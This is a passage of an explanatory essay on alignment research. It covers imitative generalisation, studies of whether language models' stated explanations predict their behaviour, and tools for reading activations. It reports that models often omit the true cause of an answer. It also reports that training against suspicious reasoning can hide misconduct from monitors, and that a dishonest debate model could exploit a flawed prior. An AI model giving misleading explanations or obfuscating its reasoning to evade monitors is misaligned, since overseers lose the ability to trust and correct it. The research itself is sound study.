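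They then asked a model to state general rules for how it handles types of request, such as requests for hate speech. Training the rules to fit the model's responses raised another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Each rule covered a class of requests, and the model wrote it without seeing its response to any particular one, so it could not adjust the rule to suit each case. Training the responses to fit the rules reduced the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests.

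Training behaviour to fit explanations comes closest to repairing Ngo's scheme. The suspicion penalty already pushes the oracle to write "wolf-like dog". Developers could then show oracle B a husky on grass and reward it for giving the label that its own description implies, which would push it towards becoming oracle A. Somebody would have to recognise a wolf-like dog, but nobody would have to know that it was a husky. However, the method would be equally good at making the oracle follow a wrong rule that sounded sensible to the judge.

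## Whether stated reasons predict what models do

If ordinary explanations already predicted behaviour, developers would have little need to train them to do it. Barnes's argument does not rule this out, and researchers have tested it on many language models since 2023. None of these models was trained using exactly Ngo's scheme, but each answers questions and gives reasons, as his oracle would.

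### Cues that go unmentioned

The best-known evidence that models' stated reasons can leave out what influenced their answers comes from tests that plant a cue in the prompt. In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved multiple-choice questions before the one they had to answer. In one version, the correct option in every solved question was (A). The models then chose (A) more often and defended it with arguments about the question's subject. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that a cue had biased, and only one mentioned the cue.

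Reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, did better in 2025. Chua and Evans found that when DeepSeek-R1 had switched its answer, it described the influence of a cue such as the professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Anthropic tested six kinds of hint that year and found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest the result depends heavily on which cues the experimenters choose and how they decide whether the model has admitted a cue's influence.

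*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, includes a cue test on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, with their chain of thought switched off. Some questions asked whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the user added an opinion. Others were MMLU questions with cues like those of Hase and Potts. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to explain its choice. When the user's opinion had decided the verdict, Qwen3-8B acknowledged this 1% of the time and Qwen3.5-397B never did. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue's influence 9% of the time and Qwen3.5-397B did so 38% of the time.

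These researchers also checked for false alarms, using answers that agreed with the cue but would have been the same without it. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts as an outside observer and blamed the user's opinion for every verdict on the Reddit posts, so its explanations didn't separate the verdicts the opinion had caused from the rest. On MMLU, it blamed the cue for about 90% of the answers the cue had caused and about 40% of the answers it hadn't caused.

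Mayne and colleagues think cue tests are becoming less useful because they need models that follow cues, and better models do so less often. The August 2026 researchers ran into this problem with Qwen3.5-397B. Experimenters often use only questions that a model gets wrong, but this model consistently gave the same wrong answer to so few MMLU questions that the researchers had to let some cues point to the right option.

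Cue tests show that a model can leave the decisive reason out of a fluent explanation, but they don't measure how often this happens when nobody has planted a cue.

### Patients, employees and trolley problems

Mayne and colleagues tested this question on six public datasets of people's records, covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, and responses to a bank's marketing. A seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. A model read a short description of a case, answered a yes-or-no question about it and explained the answer. The researchers then picked a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, and asked other models to predict what the first model would say about it.

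Each predictor guessed with and without the explanation. To compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict, the researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanations. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%. NSG would be 100% if the explanations made every prediction correct, and negative if they lowered accuracy.

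The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using five predictors and 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG, the share of the predictors' errors that explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The result held when the researchers changed the predictors, reworded the prompts or replaced the explanations written for users with chains of thought.

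Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently each time can't be predicted perfectly. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers asked two models the same questions many times. An observer who knew each model's most common answer to each question would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

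Average NSG also varied by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course.

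Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 13% to 15% of cases for the smallest models and roughly 6% to 9% for the larger ones. They checked whether the models were hiding social bias and mostly found no sign of it. In the income data, explanations misled more often when the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but differences in sex, race or age did not have this effect. The models seem to have had trouble explaining how they used the features most relevant to the task.

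### How much is self-knowledge

An explanation can help an observer predict what a model will do without containing any information specific to that model. If a patient's age and chest pain are good reasons to suspect heart disease, any competent writer might mention them, and a competent model will probably respond to them in the next case too. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer.

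The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. The Gemma 3 models do not write a hidden chain of thought that they could consult when explaining themselves, so the researchers take Gemma's advantage as evidence of introspection.

But the borrowed explanations did almost as well. GPT-5's own explanations had an NSG of 35.9%, and explanations from other families had an NSG of 31.7% when used to predict GPT-5. Across the five families, borrowed explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit. So most of the information that helped the predictors was about the case, or about how a sensible reader would judge it. That information would still be useful to a doctor, but much less useful for finding out that an oracle was counting white pixels, since another model that had labelled the dog correctly would never mention them.

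### People become more confident than accurate

The predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth also tested people, in a study from January 2026. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to related questions, with and without its explanations.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or around 15 extra correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With so few volunteers, the gain in accuracy could easily be noise, and it is far too small to justify the rise in confidence.

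The volunteers' notes suggest what went wrong. The volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Other explanations persuaded them to change a correct guess to a wrong one. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

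Language models acting as judges gained much more from the same kind of explanation. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 15. These gains may not be directly comparable with the human ones, because people had to guess every time, while the judges first decided whether the model's answer could be inferred at all. On one type of question, the weaker judge started at 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because it often gave no guess. Part of its improvement may therefore have come from answering more often. The judges' predictions also agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, so a model judge is a poor substitute for a human reader here.

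The judges often made the mistake of assuming that the model would repeat its original answer. They did so less often after reading an explanation, especially when the original answer had been wrong.

### Rationales against evidence from the input

Feature attribution is an alternative to stated reasons. It finds the parts of an input that most affect the output, usually by removing or changing them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared attributions with models' own stated reasons. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

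To make the comparison fair, the researchers turned the attributions into sentences. Most used a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence. In another version, a language model reworded the evidence to make it more fluent. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
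|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's reason, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

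The chain of thought did best by a wide margin, while a reason given after the answer helped little. This suggests asking Ngo's oracle for its explanation before its answer. But the January study found no such advantage, so the advantage may depend on the task. The rewording result also matters for a judge who penalises suspicious explanations, because the more fluent text was far less informative than the stilted template.

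Hong and Roth then gave the judge one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's chain of thought had improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and it improved predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama. In one successful example, the model was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Reading about this mismatch in the chain of thought helped the judge predict that the model would decline to answer, and it would have helped the judge predict the response of any careful reader.

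### Looking for unexpected behaviour

So far the test cases have come from planted cues or existing datasets. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which searches for strange behaviour in ordinary use and then looks for its cause. The process has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
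2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out behaviour it finds unexpected.
3. Let that model investigate by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of animation code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplied a random fraction by "max", rounded down and added "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Removing the rest of the code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the inputs did helped only a little. Gemma was apparently relying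 on the names even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly.

The investigator's account of the cause may be incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

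CHIVE also found misleading reasons in chains of thought without planting anything. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. In another example, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model nearly always wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson, and in 27 of 30 cases its reasoning did not discuss how it would portray him.

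### Three tools for reading activations

If a model's own account is unreliable, developers might try to read its reasoning from the inside. The researchers tested three tools that work on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen word or part of a word.
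- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a label such as a topic or a type of phrase.

Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that a claim about an edit was true, both with no tool and with each of the three tools. It could not run the edit itself, since that would have given it the answer. The score is the chance that it gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

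Opus scored 0.814 on claims about Gemma when it had only the transcript. It scored 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. None of the tools helped on Qwen3-8B either, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The researchers had another model spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

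The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions that Opus selected from the natural-language autoencoder stated the connection in only three. Opus had to guess from hints, which sometimes misled it. In one case, Gemma was asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Before using the autoencoder, Opus had been leaning slightly towards the right answer.

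All three tools have helped in earlier experiments where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an investigator to find it. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, however, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part matters. The researchers leave open whether activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it. They also did not test methods that intervene in a network, because intervening would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

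The transcript may be more useful when it includes a chain of thought. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the score from the transcript alone was 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the earlier tests. The researchers think the visible reasoning plausibly helped, even though it sometimes left out the cause. The tests used different claims, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

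### Predicting an edit is easier than explaining an answer

The researchers also used CHIVE's results to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict their own behaviour. After giving an answer, the model read a claim about an edit and had to say whether the claim was true. Each model was trained on 36,000 to 41,000 examples.

Both models improved substantially on new cases, including cases from simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, which were not used in training. Their scores came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. They also improved on the cue test, though no training examples targeted it. Before training, Qwen3-8B said in every case that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict, whether or not this was true. Afterwards it said so in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was not. Qwen3.5-397B, by contrast, almost never said before training that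 a cue had mattered, and afterwards it still identified only 11% of the verdicts that the user's opinion had changed.

These gains do not seem to come from introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on identical data about Qwen, then repeated this with data about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but only on the narrower task of predicting the effect of a hint. The researchers suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more data to appear when the tasks are more varied.

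Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. They were trained to write a report listing the causes of a behaviour, the edits that supported each cause and the explanations the investigator had ruled out. On the cue test, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at saying whether the cue had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 64% that Opus scored as an outsider. Qwen3-8B did not improve. It learned to blame the user's opinion over 80% of the time, but did so almost equally often when the opinion had made no difference.

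On new CHIVE cases, the researchers gave the explanations to five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations the models wrote before the training did not help. Those written afterwards helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models had learned to write confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour, and many of these were false. Weak simulators could still learn something from them, but strong ones had often worked out the right answer from the transcript and then abandoned it because of the explanation.

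The models learned to produce the form of a careful causal report more reliably than they learned to identify the causes. Training an oracle on examples of good explanations could have the same result.

### Why the studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that untrained explanations helped predict behaviour for all 18 models, while the CHIVE researchers found no benefit for either of theirs. The choice of cases probably accounts for much of the difference. Decisions about medical and employment records, such as those Mayne and colleagues used, can mostly be explained by reasons a sensible person would give anyway. CHIVE keeps only behaviour that surprised a capable reader, so sensible reasons are less likely to be the real ones. Similarly, the explanation "a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" would predict the snow-counting oracle's labels quite well on a random sample of ordinary photographs,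 but badly on a collection of the oracle's strangest answers.

How well people predict a model's answer also depends on how the new question differs from the original. In the January study, without an explanation, people predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 82% of the time when the new question replaced a word like "all" with "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. Explanations raised the first figure by two points and the second by four, so the type of question made far more difference than the explanation did.

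An older benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), set a harder test. It asked GPT-4 to predict how two small models would answer questions on twelve topics related to safety, such as harmful requests and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 saw explanations for ten similar questions but none for the question it had to predict, and the test questions included details that had not appeared in the examples. Averaged over the topics, no type of explanation, including the models' own rationales, led to better predictions than having none. The models are now very dated, but the design is close to Barnes's problem of getting from D to D*, because GPT-4 had to extract a general rule and apply it to something new.

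Conclusions also depend on what researchers compare an explanation with. People predicted 84% of GPT-4's answers to the "some" and "all" questions when they had its explanations, but they predicted 82% without them, so the explanations helped little. For the GPT-5 models in Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations removed about 36% of errors compared with no explanation, but had an advantage of only about four points over explanations borrowed from another model. The 36% figure is the right one for deciding whether to read an explanation at all, but the four-point advantage is more informative about whether the model is reporting on its own reasoning.

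A stronger predictor can make an explanation look worse, either because it needs less help or because it relies too heavily on a false statement. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the strongest available, and that better ones might gain more from the explanations or score higher without them. Developers should therefore test explanations on the kind of reader who will use them. The January result suggests that people do not simply behave like weak models, since people gained much less from the explanations than either judge did.

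Finally, nearly all these results are averages. Explanations that are usually helpful may be good enough for a person checking loan decisions one at a time, but they are less reassuring when one failure could do serious harm. Even for the larger models in the seven datasets, between 58 and 88 of every 1,000 explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer, and nothing in the text distinguishes those explanations from the rest. Mayne and colleagues say their measure may not give enough assurance where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they say it is an open question whether the results would hold for models that did.

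### When the reasoning text affects the reward

Ngo's penalty would create such an incentive. OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against suspicious reasoning text can make the text look clean while the misconduct continues. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* starts from this result.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to stop models from evading the people and systems that monitor it. This has been difficult to apply consistently. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training of its recent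 models.

The advice conflicts with Ngo's scheme if the oracle's explanation is also the reasoning it uses to reach a prediction, because the judge has to read that text to penalise it. Developers could instead show the judge only a separate explanation that the oracle writes after its prediction. But in the June comparison, reasons written after the answer improved predictions by only 3 to 5 points, compared with 18 to 24 for reasoning written before it.

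## Whether readable knowledge can carry what a model learns

Imitative generalisation avoids the conflict over grading a model's reasoning, because people judge z and also use it to make the predictions. But z then has to contain nearly everything useful that a network could learn from D, or developers would get better predictions by ignoring z and training a network on D. People must also be able to judge how plausible z is, since only that judgement rules out the white-pixel rule. These requirements conflict, because the more z contains, the harder it is to judge.

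Christiano wanted forecasts at least as good as a network's on cases like those in D. He did not think a few pages of background would be enough, because people who read them would not forecast as well as someone who had spent years practising on D. Barnes considers the form of z the core difficulty, and describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

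The simplest z is a text, such as a written guide to dog breeds. Barnes thinks explaining in words how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing somebody a few photographs. People who check a dog against a list of described features may also do worse than people who recognise it at a glance. Developers could add diagrams of each breed, but Barnes points out that this relies on people being unusually good at processing images. It is much less clear how to help people follow instructions about how proteins fold.

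Searching for a good guide is also hard. Developers train a network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect its score, but no equivalent calculation exists for the words in a guide. Christiano hoped to search only among guides that a model imitating people's suggestions could produce. He thought this might be easier than searching over neural networks, though he had not tested it.

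Christiano also expected that a text expressing complex beliefs might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the model that used it. Nobody could read a text that long, so he turned to two methods for helping people answer questions that are too big for them to answer alone.

### A library that nobody reads

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing these to copies of an AI system. Developers train the system to imitate the combined answer, then repeat the process with the improved system. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case.

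Christiano imagined z as a library of books containing facts and rules of thumb. To predict a case, two models would debate what to expect if everything in the library were true. Each could quote the passages that supported its side, and the judge would have to understand only those. For a photograph of a husky, the models would quote descriptions of similar-looking dogs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting someone consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question.

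One commenter asked Barnes why developers would need z, since two debaters could search D for whatever they needed. She replied that some answers depend on something learned from the whole of D. To establish such an answer, the debaters would need a branch as large as the dataset, and they might need another at any point in the argument. If this was impractical, developers would have to distrust the answer or hope it was right.

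The library could be too large even to write down. Christiano suggested training a model to produce any part of it on request. He doubted this would work if the library were one long text. He preferred a tree in which each complex item branches into slightly simpler items that explain it, down to items a person can read. The model would then have to explain only one level at a time.

A library that nobody reads in full might contain a passage that plays no part in predicting D but changes the answers on D*, such as a rule about dogs in harnesses when no dog in D wears one. Christiano answered that a model arguing about the library's plausibility would have an incentive to find the passage, because the passage makes z more complicated without improving its fit to D. This assumes that people can judge how much a passage should count against the whole library.

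### Ngo's doubts about the human prior

Ngo doubted that people could supply the prior. He had pictured z as a guide to reasoning about the future, but it seemed to him that only the human prior would stop z from consisting mainly of particular facts about the world. People are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and he called this the main reason we need science.

Barnes answered that science is about collecting data and measuring how well theories fit them, so it concerns the likelihood, not the prior. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data, and they prefer simple and elegant ones. She added that nobody can offer a better prior than the best judgement of people assisted by amplification. If those people thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could use it instead, so in theory the human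 prior should be at least as good as the network's.

This argument shows that developers have no better source of priors, but this source may still not be good enough. People can switch to the network's prior only if they recognise that it is better. But their own priors often don't need to be precise. In the earlier scoring of the husky instructions, people considered the description of the dog 10,000 times as likely as the white-pixel rule before they looked at D. They could be wrong about those odds by a factor of 1,000 and still choose the description, because both rules fit D equally well. Precision matters more when the worse rule fits D slightly better.

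Ngo also pointed out that a useful z will make many claims, and he had no idea how to assign a prior to all of them together, "even in theory". He didn't think people could build that prior from priors on the individual claims, because the claims may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

Intuition is little help in judging how probable z is. If z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. An excellent guide can therefore have a tiny prior, and few people could say whether the right number was one in 25,000 or one in 25 billion.

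Barnes replied that amplification would help a bit, and that people only have to compare versions of z. Suppose two versions are identical except that one contains the sentence s and the other contains s′. Then

P(z) / P(z′) = P(s | the rest of z) / P(s′ | the rest of z)

The probability of the shared text cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. But people still have to judge each sentence given the rest. "A husky looks like a wolf" is plausible by itself, but much less so if z elsewhere defines "wolf" as any animal photographed in winter. The developers also need to know how much more plausible one version is than the other, because the score adds the prior to the fit, so a better fit can make up for a lower prior. Barnes said she wasn't sure how much of an obstacle all this would be in practice.

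### Four huskies and a tomato

Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), made Ngo's worry about large conjunctions more precise. Irving was a safety researcher at DeepMind, and he assumed that a realistic z would be a network that generates statements on request. Such a network might produce these five:

1. Huskies are big dogs with fluffy coats, and they look like wolves.
2. Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like.
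3. A husky resembles a wolf and has thick, fluffy fur.
4. Any husky is a sizeable, fluffy relative of the wolf.
5. Most tomatoes are red.

If each of the five statements is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four about huskies are true is also about 90%, because they make almost the same claim. The statement about tomatoes is independent of them, so the chance that all five are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Treating all five as independent would give 0.9⁵, or 59%.

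This kind of mistake could change which z wins. Suppose a network can express the sensible description of a husky in 100 ways, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that they are all true is still about 90%. If the developers treated the 100 statements as independent, they would multiply by 0.9 another 99 times, which would take 10.4 points off the log prior. The sensible description beat the white-pixel rule by only 9.2 points in the earlier example, so a white-pixel rule stated once would now win.

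Five sentences are easy to group, but the difficulty Irving raises is that a network's statements may not fall into clear groups. Networks often represent sentences as points in a continuous space, where nearby points produce similar sentences. Moving in small steps from the husky sentence to the tomato sentence could produce a long series in which each statement closely resembles the next, though the first and last are unrelated. The series would have no natural dividing point between statements about dogs and statements about tomatoes.

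*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Bowman and colleagues had built a language model that behaved much like this. The sentences along a path were nearly always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic. But neighbours sometimes contradicted each other, as when "i can't do it" came right before "i can do it". If z contained both, its prior would be zero, because they cannot both be true. The network could avoid this by attaching a probability to each statement, but people would then have to judge the probabilities as well.

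### Judging a few statements at a time

People form opinions about complicated things, such as whether a book is reliable. Irving thinks they do this by reducing the argument to a few statements whose connections they can follow. He hoped that something similar might work for z, and called the idea the n-way assumption. It holds that the probability of all the statements together can be worked out from the probabilities of small groups of at most n statements.

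Taken literally, the assumption is false. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die, roughly as follows. Suppose one statement says the roll is 1 or 2, another says it is 1 or 3, and a third says it is 1 or 4. Each has a probability of ½. Any two are both true only if the roll is 1, so each pair has a probability of ¼, and so do all three together. If the third statement is changed to "it is 2 or 3", the probabilities of each statement and each pair stay the same, but all three can no longer be true at once.

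Someone who knew only the probabilities of the single statements and the pairs could not tell these cases apart. In a debate about z, a dishonest model could cite the pairs as evidence for a set of claims that contradict each other. Looking at larger groups does not remove the problem, because similar examples exist with more statements.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought ordinary debate might still establish z's prior. In his example, one model claims that the probability of z is 10⁻³⁰. It splits the text in half and gives the first half a probability of 10⁻¹³ and the second half, given the first, 10⁻¹⁷. The other model accepts the figure for the first half but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". One of them then argues that the sentence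 is 99% likely on its own and that nothing else in z changes this.

Irving replied that Shah's method works only if the n-way assumption holds. In that method, a person looks at only one or two statements, after the models have done the rest. But the person must judge how likely the last sentence of z is given the rest of z, which they cannot read in full. Shah saw no difference from an ordinary debate in which the models can quote from a large reference work, and asked why anyone should expect debate to settle other questions if the judge cannot settle this one. Irving answered that people may be able to judge debates on some questions and not on others. He had tried and failed to picture a debate about z's prior, and took this as some evidence that no workable version exists.

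Shah also argued that if the assumption is only approximately true, a clever enough model will eventually find a deceptive argument that exploits the error. Irving thought a safety margin could prevent this, and compared it to rounding in computer arithmetic. For some calculations, mathematicians can prove a limit on the rounding error that no inputs will exceed, however cleverly someone chooses them. To set such a margin for z, developers would have to know how the assumption fails. *Notes on Learning the Prior* proposes studying which patterns of dependence between statements cause the failures.

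The effort might be worthwhile, because a reliable prior would catch a kind of dishonesty that separate debates can miss. A model could claim in 20 different debates that 20 mutually exclusive theories were each 30% likely, and someone judging only one of these debates would not see that the probabilities added up to 600%. In another example, which Irving borrowed from the economist Tyler Cowen, economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it does not. A model could recommend both policies if people asked about them at different times. Estimating the probability of z as a whole would mean checking for such inconsistencies across many conversations.

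Hubinger suggested another way to find inconsistencies, by letting each debater point out what its opponent would have said about some other question. He noted that this works only if somebody can summarise the inconsistency briefly enough for a person to follow. An inconsistency spread over thousands of statements may have no such summary.

### A network with notes

By 2021, Christiano had become less optimistic about compressing an enormous text into a model. He now expected z to be structured somewhat like the neural network that developers would otherwise train on D. Irving also thought z would probably be the weights of a network.

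In the annotated network that Barnes describes, one note might say that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears, and another that the last neuron shows whether the dog is a husky. The developers adjust the weights and notes together, looking for a combination that people find plausible and that helps them predict the labels in D. They can start with a network they have trained on D, which already contains useful features.

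The advantage of an annotated network over text is that people don't have to understand every step. Barnes asks us to imagine a blind person labelling the photographs. With only a text, they would have to calculate where the edges were in each picture, pixel by pixel. With an annotated network, they could just check whether the detectors for floppy ears, a tail and a fluffy coat had responded. Something similar might help people with subjects such as protein folding, where everyone is in the blind labeller's position.

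But somebody has to make sure the notes are right. If z contains the label "husky detector" for what is really a snow detector, readers can't see the snow rule, as with oracle B's explanation, and people who trust the note will mislabel huskies on grass.

The false note may even fit D better than an honest one. If the note read "snow detector", people would not conclude that the dog was a husky unless z also included the rule that huskies stand on snow. Without that rule, they would give the correct labels a lower probability, so the honest z would score worse on D. Adding the rule would restore the fit, but people would find it absurd. The score has only two terms, and since the fit cannot penalise the false note, the prior must penalise it.

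Barnes hopes people would catch the false label by checking how the parts connect, which Ngo's judge cannot do. But if the snow detector were labelled "fluffy white coat" instead, its connection to the husky detector would look reasonable. People could still find the mistake by tracing what the detector responds to, or by running it on a photograph of an empty, snowy field. They would know what to test because they know what a coat is. They would find it much harder to test a protein feature that nobody has noticed or named.

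Barnes herself says it isn't clear what kind of notes would let people understand a network well enough to use all its knowledge or judge whether that knowledge is plausible.

### Microscope AI

An annotated network resembles the intended result of an earlier proposal, Microscope AI. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, suggested training a network and then examining it to find out what it has learned. People would use that knowledge in their own work and never deploy the network.

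In Barnes's account, this would make AI safer because developers would not be deploying anything that resembled an agent, and because they could inspect the knowledge before using it. They might then notice a concept that would generalise badly, or a part of the network that was pursuing its own goal.

Microscope AI trains the network and then tries to extract something readable from it, while imitative generalisation searches for something readable, z, from the start. Both need a form that people can understand and that can represent everything a network knows. Barnes says that neither has shown that such a form exists for every network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if z turns out to be an annotated copy of the network developers would have trained anyway, imitative generalisation may amount to a version of Microscope AI.

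The best example Barnes had in 2021 was OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what each significant neuron and layer in several vision networks responds to. Its builders learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by using it. She thought it was hard to say whether the pictures let people use everything the networks had learned. Later tools describe a language model's activations in words, but in the CHIVE tests they did not help a capable model predict the effects of edits.

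Irving raised another difficulty in a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*. Some of a network's knowledge is statistical, and he could not see how to communicate it to people without a simplifying assumption like the n-way assumption. He thought developers would then have to either show that whatever the assumption missed was too small to be dangerous, or use a method like the one *Eliciting latent knowledge* looks for to restrict the model to acting on the knowledge people can read.

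### Rules chosen by a learned reader

Researchers have not built all of imitative generalisation, but some have run experiments that involve searching for knowledge in a readable form. *Explanatory Learning* (2022), an early example, used a small artificial world called Odeen. In each problem, a hidden rule assigns one of two labels to each arrangement of shapes.

One network proposes rules, written as strings of symbols. A second network, the interpreter, reads each rule and predicts the label it implies for each arrangement. The interpreter learned what the symbols mean from other rules and their examples. The system keeps the rule that leads the interpreter to the most correct predictions, then uses it on new arrangements. The system found the rules behind new problems more successfully than networks of similar size and design that learned to do the whole task at once.

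Rules are chosen by how well a reader can predict with them, which is the same logic as the fit to D in Christiano's score. But the reader is a network, and it may use a string of symbols differently from a person. Nobody rates how plausible the rules are either. The network that proposes them favours rules like those it has seen, which is at most a weak substitute for a human prior. Odeen's rules are also short and exact, so the experiment does not show whether readable text could hold what a large network learns from messy data.

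### Learning stored in a system prompt

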